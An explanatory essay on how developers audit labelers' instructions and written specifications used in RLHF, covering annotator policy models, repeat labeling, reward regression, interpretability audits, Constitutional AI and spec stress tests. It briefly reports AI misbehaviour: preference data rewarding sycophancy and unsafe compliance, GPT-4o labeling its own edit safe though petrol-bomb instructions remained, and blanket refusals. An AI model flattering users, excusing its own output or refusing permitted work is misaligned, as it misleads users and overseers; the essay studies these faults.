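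A company can tell users about human review without disclosing what the reviewers reward. OpenAI came closer to disclosing this in May 2024 with the first draft of its Model Spec (*Large Language Model Spec*, 2024). The company said it intended researchers and data labelers to use the draft as guidelines for creating RLHF data. Parts of the draft came from documentation that OpenAI had already used for this purpose, but OpenAI had not yet used the draft itself.

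A public specification like this lets outsiders see what the developer wants. Labelers also need working instructions, such as how to score a response with two different faults or when to escalate a task. Without seeing those instructions, outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the developer's aims but can't tell whether labelers had the rules they needed to support those aims.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), has a separate indicator for labelers' instructions. A company earns the point if it makes a reasonable effort to disclose the instructions behind most of its human-made data. In the May 2024 edition, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) gives GPT-4 zero on this indicator. GPT-4 also scored zero on disclosure of labelers' wages, locations and employers, but the company earned a point for describing protections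 such as the right to opt out of unpleasant tasks.

OpenAI said it was withholding details of GPT-4's training because of competition and safety. Both concerns are understandable, since a detailed manual could help rivals copy a model or help users find harmful requests that labelers had overlooked. Willison accepts that Meta had reasons to keep its standards confidential, but argues that such documents are among the best available guides to how AI systems should behave. The Meta case also supports publication, because the company removed its rules on romantic roleplay with children only after a journalist saw them.

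The European Union's AI Act requires some documentation, though mostly for regulators. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models in the EU have had to keep technical records of their training methods, their main design choices and what they designed the model to optimise for. The records must also cover where the data came from and how the company selected and curated it. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the 2025 date.

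Companies must give these records to the EU's AI Office on request, while the public gets only a summary of the training content. The list of required records for general-purpose models doesn't mention labelers' instructions. A manual could be relevant to a model's design choices or data curation, but a company could plausibly describe both without handing it over. The Act's list for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, does mention labeling procedures.

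## Auditing instructions through labels: Apple's annotator policy models

A company can write a clear manual and still not know how its labelers understood it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, by Oesterling, Ren and colleagues at Apple (2026), describes a way to infer part of this from their labels. The researchers take the "safe" and "unsafe" labels that one person has given and look for a short set of rules, called an annotator policy model, that would produce nearly the same labels. If two people worked from the same instructions and their policy models differ, the wording of the instructions may be the cause.

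### Why labelers disagree

Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three sources of disagreement because each needs a different remedy.

In an operational failure, a labeler misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly. For example, a labeler who should judge only a chatbot's reply might mark it unsafe because the user's question was vile. The remedy is better training and quality control.

An ambiguous policy can be read in more than one way, and the remedy is to clarify it. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a chatbot may quote a slur in a lesson about racism.

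When labelers' values differ, for example about how much sexual detail is acceptable in a health answer, the developer has to deliberate about how to accommodate their views.

Most projects settle disagreements between labelers by majority vote, whatever the cause. If six labelers in ten misread the task the same way, their answer becomes the official label.

A policy model needs only the labels, so developers don't have to ask labelers for their reasons. Collecting explanations adds time and cost, and Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision.

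### How a policy model works

The method starts with a vocabulary of concepts. The researchers had GPT-4o list every safety-relevant word and phrase in BeaverTails, the dataset built from Anthropic's red-team data. They removed near-duplicates, grouped the rest and had GPT-4o name each group, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition". This left 483 concepts, including weaponry, drug acquisition and pet care.

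A program then marks each concept as present (1) or absent (0) in each text. It uses an embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The concepts whose numbers are closest to the text's are marked present, on average about ten of the 483. Every labeler's policy model uses the same marks, so any difference between two policy models should come from how the labelers treat a concept.

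Finally, the researchers fit a simple model to each labeler's labels, in one of two forms. The first is a weighted sum:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₄₈₃c₄₈₃)

Each c is a concept's mark, and each w is that concept's weight, which can't be negative. σ is the function used in the Bradley-Terry model, and b sets the starting point. When GPT-4o acted as the labeler, weaponry had a weight of 1.328 and explosives 0.988. Suppose, for illustration, that b is −2. A text with no relevant concepts then has a 12% chance of an unsafe label. Weaponry raises the chance to 34%, so the model still predicts "safe". Weaponry and explosives together raise it to 58%, so the prediction changes to "unsafe".

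The second form is a list of rules. For GPT-4o, a text is unsafe if it contains weaponry, explosives or evasion techniques, or if it contains drug types together with an exchange of goods, among other rules.

In both forms, a text counts as safe unless a concept counts against it. Oesterling and colleagues argue that people call a text unsafe because of something in it, such as an insult. This assumption keeps the rules readable and excludes ones like "unsafe if it doesn't mention food". But a text can also be unsafe because of what it omits. A recipe with no peanut warning would be labeled safe unless someone had added "missing allergy warning" as a concept.

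The concepts are meant to describe plain facts about a text and leave the judgment to the labeler. "Weaponry" does this, but the list also includes "danger", "unacceptability" and "offensive content". "Offensive content" has the largest weight in GPT-4o's policy model for a second dataset, WildGuardMix. Learning that a labeler rejects offensive content doesn't tell a developer what the labeler finds offensive, which is what an ambiguous policy leaves open.

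### How well the rules predict labels

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models acting as labelers. The prompt asked for "safe" or "unsafe" without defining either word, and any two of the models disagreed on 10–20% of the BeaverTails examples. These are the results for the rule lists on examples that the researchers had held back for testing:

| Labeler | BeaverTails: accuracy | BeaverTails: unsafe labels predicted | WildGuardMix: accuracy | WildGuardMix: unsafe labels predicted |
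|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen2 7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Datasets' original labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

The BeaverTails figures cover only its category for drugs, weapons and banned substances. Oesterling and colleagues summarise the accuracy as over 80%, but on this dataset that is true only for some labelers. Accuracy can also make a policy model look better than it is. If 70% of a labeler's labels are "safe", a model that always predicts "safe" is right 70% of the time. The share of unsafe labels it predicts correctly is more informative here, and for some labelers the rules miss about half of them.

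Another test used labelers with known policies. GPT-4o played "Alice", who had instructions to treat weapons as safe, and "Bob", who had instructions to treat drugs as safe. The researchers compared the two policy models and found that the concepts unique to Alice's all concerned drugs, while those unique to Bob's all concerned weapons. The method recovered the difference from labels alone, but most instruction gaps are narrower than this one, which was easy to find because Alice and Bob disagreed about an entire subject.

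The researchers also checked whether the policy models had identified the real reasons for a label. They took a text labeled unsafe, had GPT-4o remove the concepts that the policy model gave as the reasons, and sent the new version to the labeler. The policy model and the labeler agreed on most of the edited texts. But some edits would have led any labeler to change the label, such as one that turned advice on posting a bomb into advice on posting a gift. In another case, GPT-4o was both editor and labeler. It left instructions for a petrol bomb intact, added a note that they were fictional, and then labeled the edited text safe.

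### What the human labels revealed

Oesterling and colleagues took their human labels from a Google dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. All 123 raters, who lived in the United States, judged every conversation, and so did safety experts.

The Apple team drew up a new list of 54 concepts, some of which describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as "asking follow-up questions" and "changing the subject". They fitted one rule list to each rater's labels and another to the experts' labels, then looked for rules that appeared in a rater's list but not in the experts' list.

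Some raters marked a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues call this an operational failure because raters were supposed to judge only the reply. They also found two ambiguities in the policy. It didn't clearly cover replies that changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or replies that asked follow-up questions about a harmful topic. Some raters objected to each kind of reply, but the experts accepted both.

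In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" A rater could reasonably call this safe because the chatbot endorsed nothing, or unsafe because it did not correct the false claim.

The questions that raters answered, as Aroyo and colleagues summarise them, complicate these diagnoses. The screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply, but the question about harm asked whether "the conversation" contained harmful content. Raters who judged the whole conversation may have been doing what the question asked, in which case the fault lay in the instructions. Another question covered "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic". A follow-up question could count as engaging, and a change of subject as downplaying. If raters read it that way, the instructions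 did cover deflection, and they left the chatbot with very few acceptable replies.

Oesterling and colleagues used only the overall label, under which a conversation is unsafe if the rater answers "yes" to any of 16 questions. The dataset's separate answers to those questions could show whether raters who objected to deflection had said "yes" to the one about controversial topics.

All three patterns involve raters who were stricter than the experts, but raters were more often too lenient by the experts' standard. Aroyo and colleagues found that in 30% of the conversations, the experts saw a problem and most raters didn't, while the reverse happened in 4%. Looking for rules that the experts had and the raters lacked might therefore reveal more important gaps.

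Careless work could also explain some of the unusual rules. The Apple team counts the ratings of all 123 people, including 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had flagged for problems such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

### What a policy model can't settle

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and differing values is often blurry. They use the flat-Earth conversation as an example of differing values, because millennial raters saw the reply as unsafe while older raters were more likely to accept it. But the complaint is that the chatbot changed the subject, and elsewhere they treat changing the subject as a sign of an ambiguous policy. Both descriptions may be right, because a developer could clarify the policy by requiring the chatbot to correct false claims first, but doing so would also mean siding with the millennials.

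Oesterling and colleagues used their method to identify where instructions may be unclear, but they didn't rewrite the questions to see whether the same people would then agree. They leave policy revision to future work, along with measuring whether it changes a trained model's behaviour. They also note that a policy model can reveal what labelers disagree about, but not why.

Some of the rules may rest on very few conversations. One rule that distinguished college-educated raters from less educated ones combined four concepts, including misinformation and refusal by the chatbot. It matched a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which does not seem to be a refusal.

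A policy model is also limited to the cases that labelers saw. OpenAI's blanket refusals came from a shortage of low-rated refusals in the data, and policy models fitted to those labels could have looked sensible. Comparing labelers also won't reveal a misreading they all share, unless the developer has labels from the people who set the standard, as in DICES.

Finally, the method models verdicts on single texts, so it can't show which of two safe answers a labeler would prefer.

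### Agreement and repeat labeling

The cheapest audit is to have several people label the same examples and count how often they agree. Low agreement shows that something is wrong without identifying what, and high agreement can be misleading because labelers may all follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make this argument in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had worked on labeling projects. Like any other measurement, they argue, labeling can be repeatable and still wrong. They also divide the causes of bad labels more finely than the Apple team does, into error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeler's identity.

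Agreement is more useful for finding gaps when a project measures it early and acts on the results. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot examples to expose ambiguities and missing rules. The team then answered labelers' questions and revised the guidelines before the main work began. If an awkward case makes up 5% of the data, a random pilot of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one. If it makes up 1%, the chance is about 40%.

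In the main work, five people labeled each example, and all five chose different labels on only about 1% of examples. The researchers take this as evidence that the remaining disagreements didn't come from unclear guidelines. That inference seems too strong, because a rule with two natural readings would split labelers into two groups rather than five.

Repeat labeling instead compares people's labels with their own earlier ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them returned three days later to judge the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first found one answer much better and 59% where they had found it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their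 reward model only on the strong preferences.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1 to 100. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. In 44 of those 136 pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model that wrote it were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

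The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the raters had no real preference, such as when they rated a greeting. In another 14, they thought raters had formed a preference on the spot, depending on what they noticed. One person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and then 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The change in score points to a possible gap in the instructions, because a rule about neutrality on controversial people might have made clear how to rate the answer.

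Discarding inconsistent labelers could change what a model learns from the data. In PluriHarms, another dataset, the more consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

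### Asking labelers what a criterion means

Repeat labeling can't detect a labeler who misreads a criterion consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each of them could repeat their own answers a month later and pass every consistency check.

To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest statistical comparisons between groups of labelers and cognitive interviews, a survey research technique in which people explain how they understand a question. An interviewer might ask a labeler to put "helpful" in their own words, then show two answers and ask which one fits better. They didn't conduct any of these interviews themselves. Harvey and colleagues did conduct interviews, but to learn how research teams organise labeling.

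The Apple team's doubts about self-reports apply here too, but less strongly, because explaining what a word means is easier than reconstructing why you chose one answer over another days earlier. Researchers could also combine the two methods, using policy models to identify the labelers who treat deflection differently and interviews to find out whether those labelers misread the question or disagree with it.

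Interviews work less well for catching labelers who don't read the answers, since few would admit it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes an interface that tracks the mouse to record which parts of an answer a labeler reads, skips or rereads. The researchers hope these records will help separate differences of opinion from low confidence and poor work. In their data, however, reading less of an answer wasn't associated with more disagreement.

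### Regression on reward scores

An audit can also skip the labelers and examine what the reward model learned from them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. They had GPT-4 Turbo mark every conversation for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were qualities that the data was supposed to teach. The other 17, such as eloquence and a positive tone, were qualities that a reward model might pick up by accident. They then fitted a regression:

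reward = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₁₉f₁₉ + error

Each f is 1 if the conversation has the feature and 0 otherwise. α differs for each prompt, so the regression in effect compares two answers to the same prompt. Each β estimates how many points a feature adds to the reward if the other features stay the same.

Revel and colleagues ran the regression on two small public reward models. Both had trained on the same data, but one had also trained on HH-RLHF. Harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points in the model without HH-RLHF and raised it by 2.09 points in the model with it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless answer would beat an otherwise equal harmful one 30% of the time in the first model and 89% of the time in the second. Eloquence raised the score by 1.40 points in the first model and by 0.81 points in the second.

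This is the main reason to use the method to find instruction gaps. If a quality that isn't in the manual earns a large reward, the developer has a possible gap to investigate. Comparing reward models from before and after training on the labels helps show whether the preference came from the labels or was already there.

In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model still gave the higher score to the answer that labelers had rejected. Where both reward models disagreed with the labelers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the labelers on only 34% of pairs. Revel and colleagues suspect that many such pairs are ambiguous. Anthropic had left "helpful" and "harmless" largely undefined, so it is often unclear which judgment was right.

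In another test, a language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with labelers fell by 3 percentage points. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by 13%, so it was partly rewarding tone.

The weakness of this method is that somebody has to choose the features in advance. If the list includes refusals but not claims of confusion, the regression can't isolate the reward for "I don't understand the question". Revel and colleagues acknowledge they have no systematic way to identify the accidental features. They also found that some marks changed when a different language model did the marking.

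### Interpretability applied to preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) take features from inside a language model instead of choosing them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They group features that often appear together into clusters and use another language model to draft a description of each cluster.

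They applied this to Dolci, a public preference dataset, before training a model on it. For a given kind of prompt, they measured how much more often a concept appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, then subtracted the same difference for all other prompts. Suppose praise for the user is 30 points more common in preferred answers to physics questions, but only 5 points more common elsewhere. The result would be 25 points, and they would predict that training will make the model flatter people who ask about physics.

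The numbers in that example are invented, but the audit found a real case like it in Dolci, which rewarded sycophantic answers to physics questions in particular. It also found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, questionable fan fiction, and link-filled answers about sensitive subjects.

Unlike the Apple team, Bhalla and colleagues tested their predictions by training a model on Dolci with Direct Preference Optimization and comparing the concepts in its answers before and after. Their predictions for the dataset as a whole explained about 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed (an R² of 0.9). Their predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data, so they had little influence on training. As predicted, the model refused fewer harmful requests after training.

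The audit shows what the comparisons reward, but it doesn't trace a behaviour back to the instructions labelers were given. A developer who finds flattery in the physics data still has to check whether labelers had a rule about it.

Identifying a fault also doesn't guarantee that it can be fixed. Bhalla and colleagues tried to suppress four of the behaviours during training, and only the drop in made-up links was statistically significant. They had even less success with sycophancy in general. The model was already sycophantic before it trained on Dolci, and outside physics they found few clearly sycophantic answers in the data. They conclude that a behaviour is hard to change in this way when the data has too little signal about it.

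### A worked audit

Suppose a hiking shop hires ten labelers to train its chatbot and gives them these instructions: "Mark an answer unsafe if it encourages a dangerous walk. Between two safe answers, choose the friendlier one."

It has at least three gaps. First, "encourages" is ambiguous. When customers ask for the route along a narrow ridge, five labelers mark any directions as unsafe, while the other five object only if the chatbot urges the customer to go. Second, it has no criterion for accuracy, so a cheerful answer that describes a 16-mile walk as 6 miles beats a dull one that gets the distance right. Third, the shop collected all its prompts in July and has no rule about seasons, so no prompt mentions snow or ice.

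| Audit | "Encourages" | Accuracy | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rates | Found, if broken down by topic | Missed | Missed |
| Repeat labeling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Policy models | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Interviews | Found | Found, if someone asks | Found only by luck |
| Regression on reward scores | Missed | Found, if errors are a listed feature | Missed |
| Interpretability | Probably missed | Probably missed | Missed |

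An overall agreement rate would hide the dispute about the ridge. Two randomly chosen labelers agree on ridge questions 44% of the time, but if those questions make up a tenth of the data and everyone agrees on the rest, the overall rate is still 94%. Having the same labelers repeat the task would show even higher agreement, since members of both camps would give the same answers every time.

Policy models would separate the camps if the list of concepts had separate entries for giving directions and urging someone to go. They would not reveal the accuracy problem, because the wrong distance affects which answer labelers prefer, not which ones they mark unsafe. An interviewer could uncover it by asking what to do with a friendly answer that contains a mistake.

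The regression would miss the ridge for a different reason. If the two camps label equally many comparisons and cancel each other out, the reward model learns a weight of about zero for giving directions, just as it would if the labelers were indifferent to them. Interpretability would have a similar problem, because directions would be about as common in the preferred answers as in the rejected ones. It would show that preferred answers are cheerful, as the shop requested, but it probably wouldn't pick out the wrong distances, because "6 miles" looks like any other distance.

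A labeler who climbs in January might mention in an interview that the prompts lack winter questions. Otherwise, the shop could find this gap without any labels by counting the questions its customers ask in each month of the year and comparing them with its prompts.

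## Written specifications read by AI labelers

The hiking shop could also replace its ten labelers with a language model that reads the same instructions. The model would probably treat directions along the ridge the same way nearly every time, so the dispute over "encourages" would disappear from the labels. The word would still be vague. The model would apply one meaning, possibly not the shop's, and no disagreement between labelers would alert anyone to the problem.

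### Anthropic's constitution

In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI method replaced human harmlessness labelers with a model that applied short written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in two phases.

In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers harmful requests. A copy of it criticises each answer against a principle drawn at random from a list called the constitution, and the original model revises the answer. After several rounds, Anthropic trains a new model on the revisions. In the second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and an AI labeler picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle. These comparisons shape the reward, as human labelers' choices did before.

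The principles given to AI labelers leave much to interpretation. One principle is to prefer the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. An ethical person might admit that a friend's haircut is bad, but a polite one might not. He et al. object that the method doesn't check whether a principle applies to the conversation.

Drawing principles at random leaves the priority between them unstated, so the number of principles on each side of a conflict acts as the ranking. Suppose a constitution has ten principles that bear on the haircut, six favouring tact and four favouring candour. If the AI labeler always follows the principle it draws, the tactful answer wins 60% of comparisons. By the formula from the flattery example, with β = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of tact by about 58. If the developer adds a principle that only rewords one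 of the six, the multiplier rises to about 270.

*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) chooses safety rules to suit each pair of answers. It compares choosing rules at random to a judge applying traffic law to a cybercrime. A language model scored both answers under rules from a pool of 100. For each pair, the method used the five rules on which the answers differed most, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt, and labelled the answer with the higher average score as better. A reward model trained on these labels had the top safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025. The method mostly avoids irrelevant rules, but the five it selects count equally, so the developer still hasn't decided which should take priority when they conflict.

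### Measuring labelers' discretion

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested how often written principles settle a comparison between two answers. They used 21 principles from a project in which Anthropic had asked the public to help write a constitution. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which one better followed each principle, or whether neither did.

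If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, there is a consensus and the labeler has nothing to decide. If principles favour different answers, the labeler has to choose between them. If no principle favours either answer, the labeler can pick one for any reason.

In two public safety datasets, Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and PKU-SafeRLHF, the principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. The rest showed consensus or indifference. Buyl and colleagues also counted how often a labeler went against a consensus, which they call arbitrariness.

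| Labeler | Against consensus, Anthropic data | Against consensus, PKU data |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models | 21–23% | 13–18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's score means little because it was compared with its own earlier judgments. "Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for the human labelers. Anthropic's labelers never saw these 21 principles and were asked to pick the more harmful answer, so many of their departures may reflect different instructions. Still, the two other commercial models in the table matched GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles more closely than people did. Small models could do much worse. Llama-3 8B, for example, went against the consensus in 66% of the Anthropic pairs on which it stated a preference.

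The study inferred how each labeler ranked the principles when they conflicted. Anthropic's human labelers gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to being helpful or protecting free speech. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each ordered more than a third of all pairs of principles the opposite way from the human labelers, and DeepSeek-V3 did so for about half, as a random ranking would. The three models ranked the principles similarly, mostly placing support for democracy, human rights and non-Western views near the top.

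The study didn't test whether clearer principles would help, but its definitions suggest a tradeoff between coverage and conflict. Adding principles leaves fewer response pairs where no principle favours either response, but creates more chances for conflict. Narrowing the principles has the opposite effect.

### The Model Spec as labeling guidance

OpenAI meant the first draft of its Model Spec to guide labelers. The company also planned to explore how far its models could learn directly from the document (*Introducing the Model Spec*).

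Much of OpenAI's draft Model Spec resembles a labeling manual. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* describes most of it as rules for formatting very complex RLHF data. One rule ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking would have helped InstructGPT's labelers, who may have rewarded hedging too much. Labelers can easily apply it when they know the right answer.

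The Model Spec also has a "chain of command". As OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains, instructions from OpenAI come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. This order settles many conflicts between people at different levels, but not conflicts between two of OpenAI's own principles at the same level.

Models now do much of the reading of written specifications. OpenAI's models, for instance, work through examples of how the principles apply. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes three other ways developers use specifications in training. They have AI labelers compare answers under written principles, or they break a specification into true-or-false statements, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards. In deliberative alignment, they train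 a model to reason through the safety rules before it answers. In each case, a model receives any vague passage without a human labeler who might ask what it means.

### How the stress test worked

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, looked for such passages by creating conflicts between values. They started with 3,307 values that earlier research had identified in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had three language models write a user request for each pair in which the two values conflicted. The models also wrote two versions of each request in which the user clearly favoured one value.

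In one scenario, a user about to present to a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. A model can do what the user asked or give sound business advice, but it can't fully do both. After the team removed refusals and incomplete attempts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained, and the main analysis used about 300,000 that differed sufficiently from one another.

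Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus first wrote descriptions of possible answers, from one that strongly opposed a value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6), and then matched the real answers to these descriptions. The disagreement score is

D = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

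where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If six models score 5 for following the user's instructions and six score 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

Models from different companies can be expected to disagree because each company has its own rules. Comparing OpenAI's five models is more informative because the company trained them all to follow the same Model Spec. Three AI judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given the full Model Spec and decided whether each answer complied with it, violated it or was ambiguous. The table counts an answer as flagged if most of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

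| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five models passed | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is the most informative. If five models give very different answers and the rules permit a good one, at least one model should find it. When all five fail, the rules may not permit any good answer. All five failed 4.6 times as often in scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed as in scenarios drawn at random. The rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

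The link is a correlation, however. A difficult request could make the models disagree and also make all of them err, even under a perfect specification. Nobody rewrote the disputed passages and retrained a model to see whether its behaviour became more consistent. The team also designed the scenarios to cause trouble, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users run into it. The method is more convincing as a search tool, because a developer will find faults faster by reading the scenarios on which its models disagree most than by reading scenarios at random.

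### Contradictions and silences

In one harmless example, a user asked about charging different prices in regions with different incomes. One OpenAI model stressed fairness to poorer customers, and another stressed what the market would bear. The judges flagged both answers under rules to "assume an objective point of view" and not to have an agenda. Both answers were reasonable, though, and probably no one could give useful advice on the question without some view of what prices are for. A labeler comparing the two could fault both under these rules but would have no rule for choosing between them.

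Other scenarios exposed a direct contradiction between two principles in the Model Spec, that a model should assume users have good intentions and that it should withhold dangerous information. When a request could come from a legitimate researcher and the rules on dangerous information don't explicitly cover it, refusing breaks the first principle and helping risks breaking the second. Since both principles come from OpenAI, the chain of command doesn't determine which takes priority.

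Zhang and colleagues also see a contradiction in all five models' refusal to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The Model Spec allows any topic and any point on a spectrum of opinion, and in one of its examples a model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without moralising. This case is weaker because a tobacco company can have an honest business plan, whereas the essay would need to mislead its readers about evidence. A labeler could reasonably treat the two differently, but would have to work out that distinction alone.

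The Model Spec gave clear rules on safety in some places where it gave none on quality. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models declined to explain how to make a gun. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternatives, but all the answers counted as compliant. An AI labeler that checked only for compliance would score them equally, so training on its scores would not favour the more helpful refusals. Anthropic's labelers had a similar gap in their instructions in 2022, when they were not told to mark down evasive answers.

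The judges often read the rules differently. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68–77% of answers, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights.

In one dispute, a user asked for a full breakdown of a bank's algorithm for assessing loans, and the model offered a simplified example instead. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer as educational, while o3 flagged it as financial advice without a disclaimer. Claude 4 Sonnet was the stricter judge in another dispute, where a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. It flagged the answer as inaccurate for leaving out established science, while o3 accepted it because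 nothing in it was false.

Any of these judges could serve as an AI labeler. Claude 4 Sonnet would mark down about a third more answers than o3 under the same specification. The developer's choice of labeler therefore determines whatever the specification leaves open, much as the choice of crowdworkers did for Anthropic's early data.

### Rewriting rules and fixing how to read them

He et al. tested two remedies borrowed from law. A legislature can clarify a statute, and courts can adopt shared conventions for interpreting it. They turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into plain rules and asked five openly available models whether answers from real chatbot conversations complied with them.

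They measured inconsistency with entropy:

D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges that return verdict y. With five judges and two possible verdicts, D is 0 if they all agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was over 85%.

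One likely reason is that many rules require something that most conversations don't call for. For example, it would be absurd to fail an onion soup recipe for not showing a desire to benefit humanity.

The researchers took the five most disputed rules and gave every judge the same convention for reading them, such as interpreting a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They tested 12 conventions on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the judges had no convention. Which conventions helped depended on the rule. Almost all of them made judges more consistent on the rule about avoiding unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about benefiting humanity.

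Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. A small model generated new wordings for five other disputed rules, and the researchers kept those that made a judge's verdict depend least on which of the 12 conventions it followed. On conversations not used in the rewriting, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised version only forbids promoting or condoning them. The rule's entropy dropped from 0.265 to 0.027, and the soup recipe now passes without dispute. A chatbot that describes a massacre with complete indifference also passes, though it might have failed under the original rule. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who wanted answers to actively oppose these things would disagree.

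Clearer rules and shared conventions both reduced inconsistency, but judges can agree and still be wrong. If every judge failed the soup recipe for neglecting global risks, entropy would still be zero. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee a rule matches its author's intent. They also tested the rewritten rules on only one model, which read them in 12 ways, so another model could still read them differently.

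### Combining people and models

People can supply some of the missing intent by labeling examples for a model to follow. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a pipeline that began with 40 million public comparisons. In the first stage, a language model drafted a separate guideline for each comparison, and people checked and edited the guidelines for the comparisons they labeled. AI labelers then judged further comparisons, using similar human-labeled cases as examples.

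After each of eight rounds, the team also tested the reward model on the human labels, found the comparisons it got wrong, and retrieved similar ones for relabeling. Later, AI labelers and reward models processed the remaining data without human involvement and kept 26 million comparisons.

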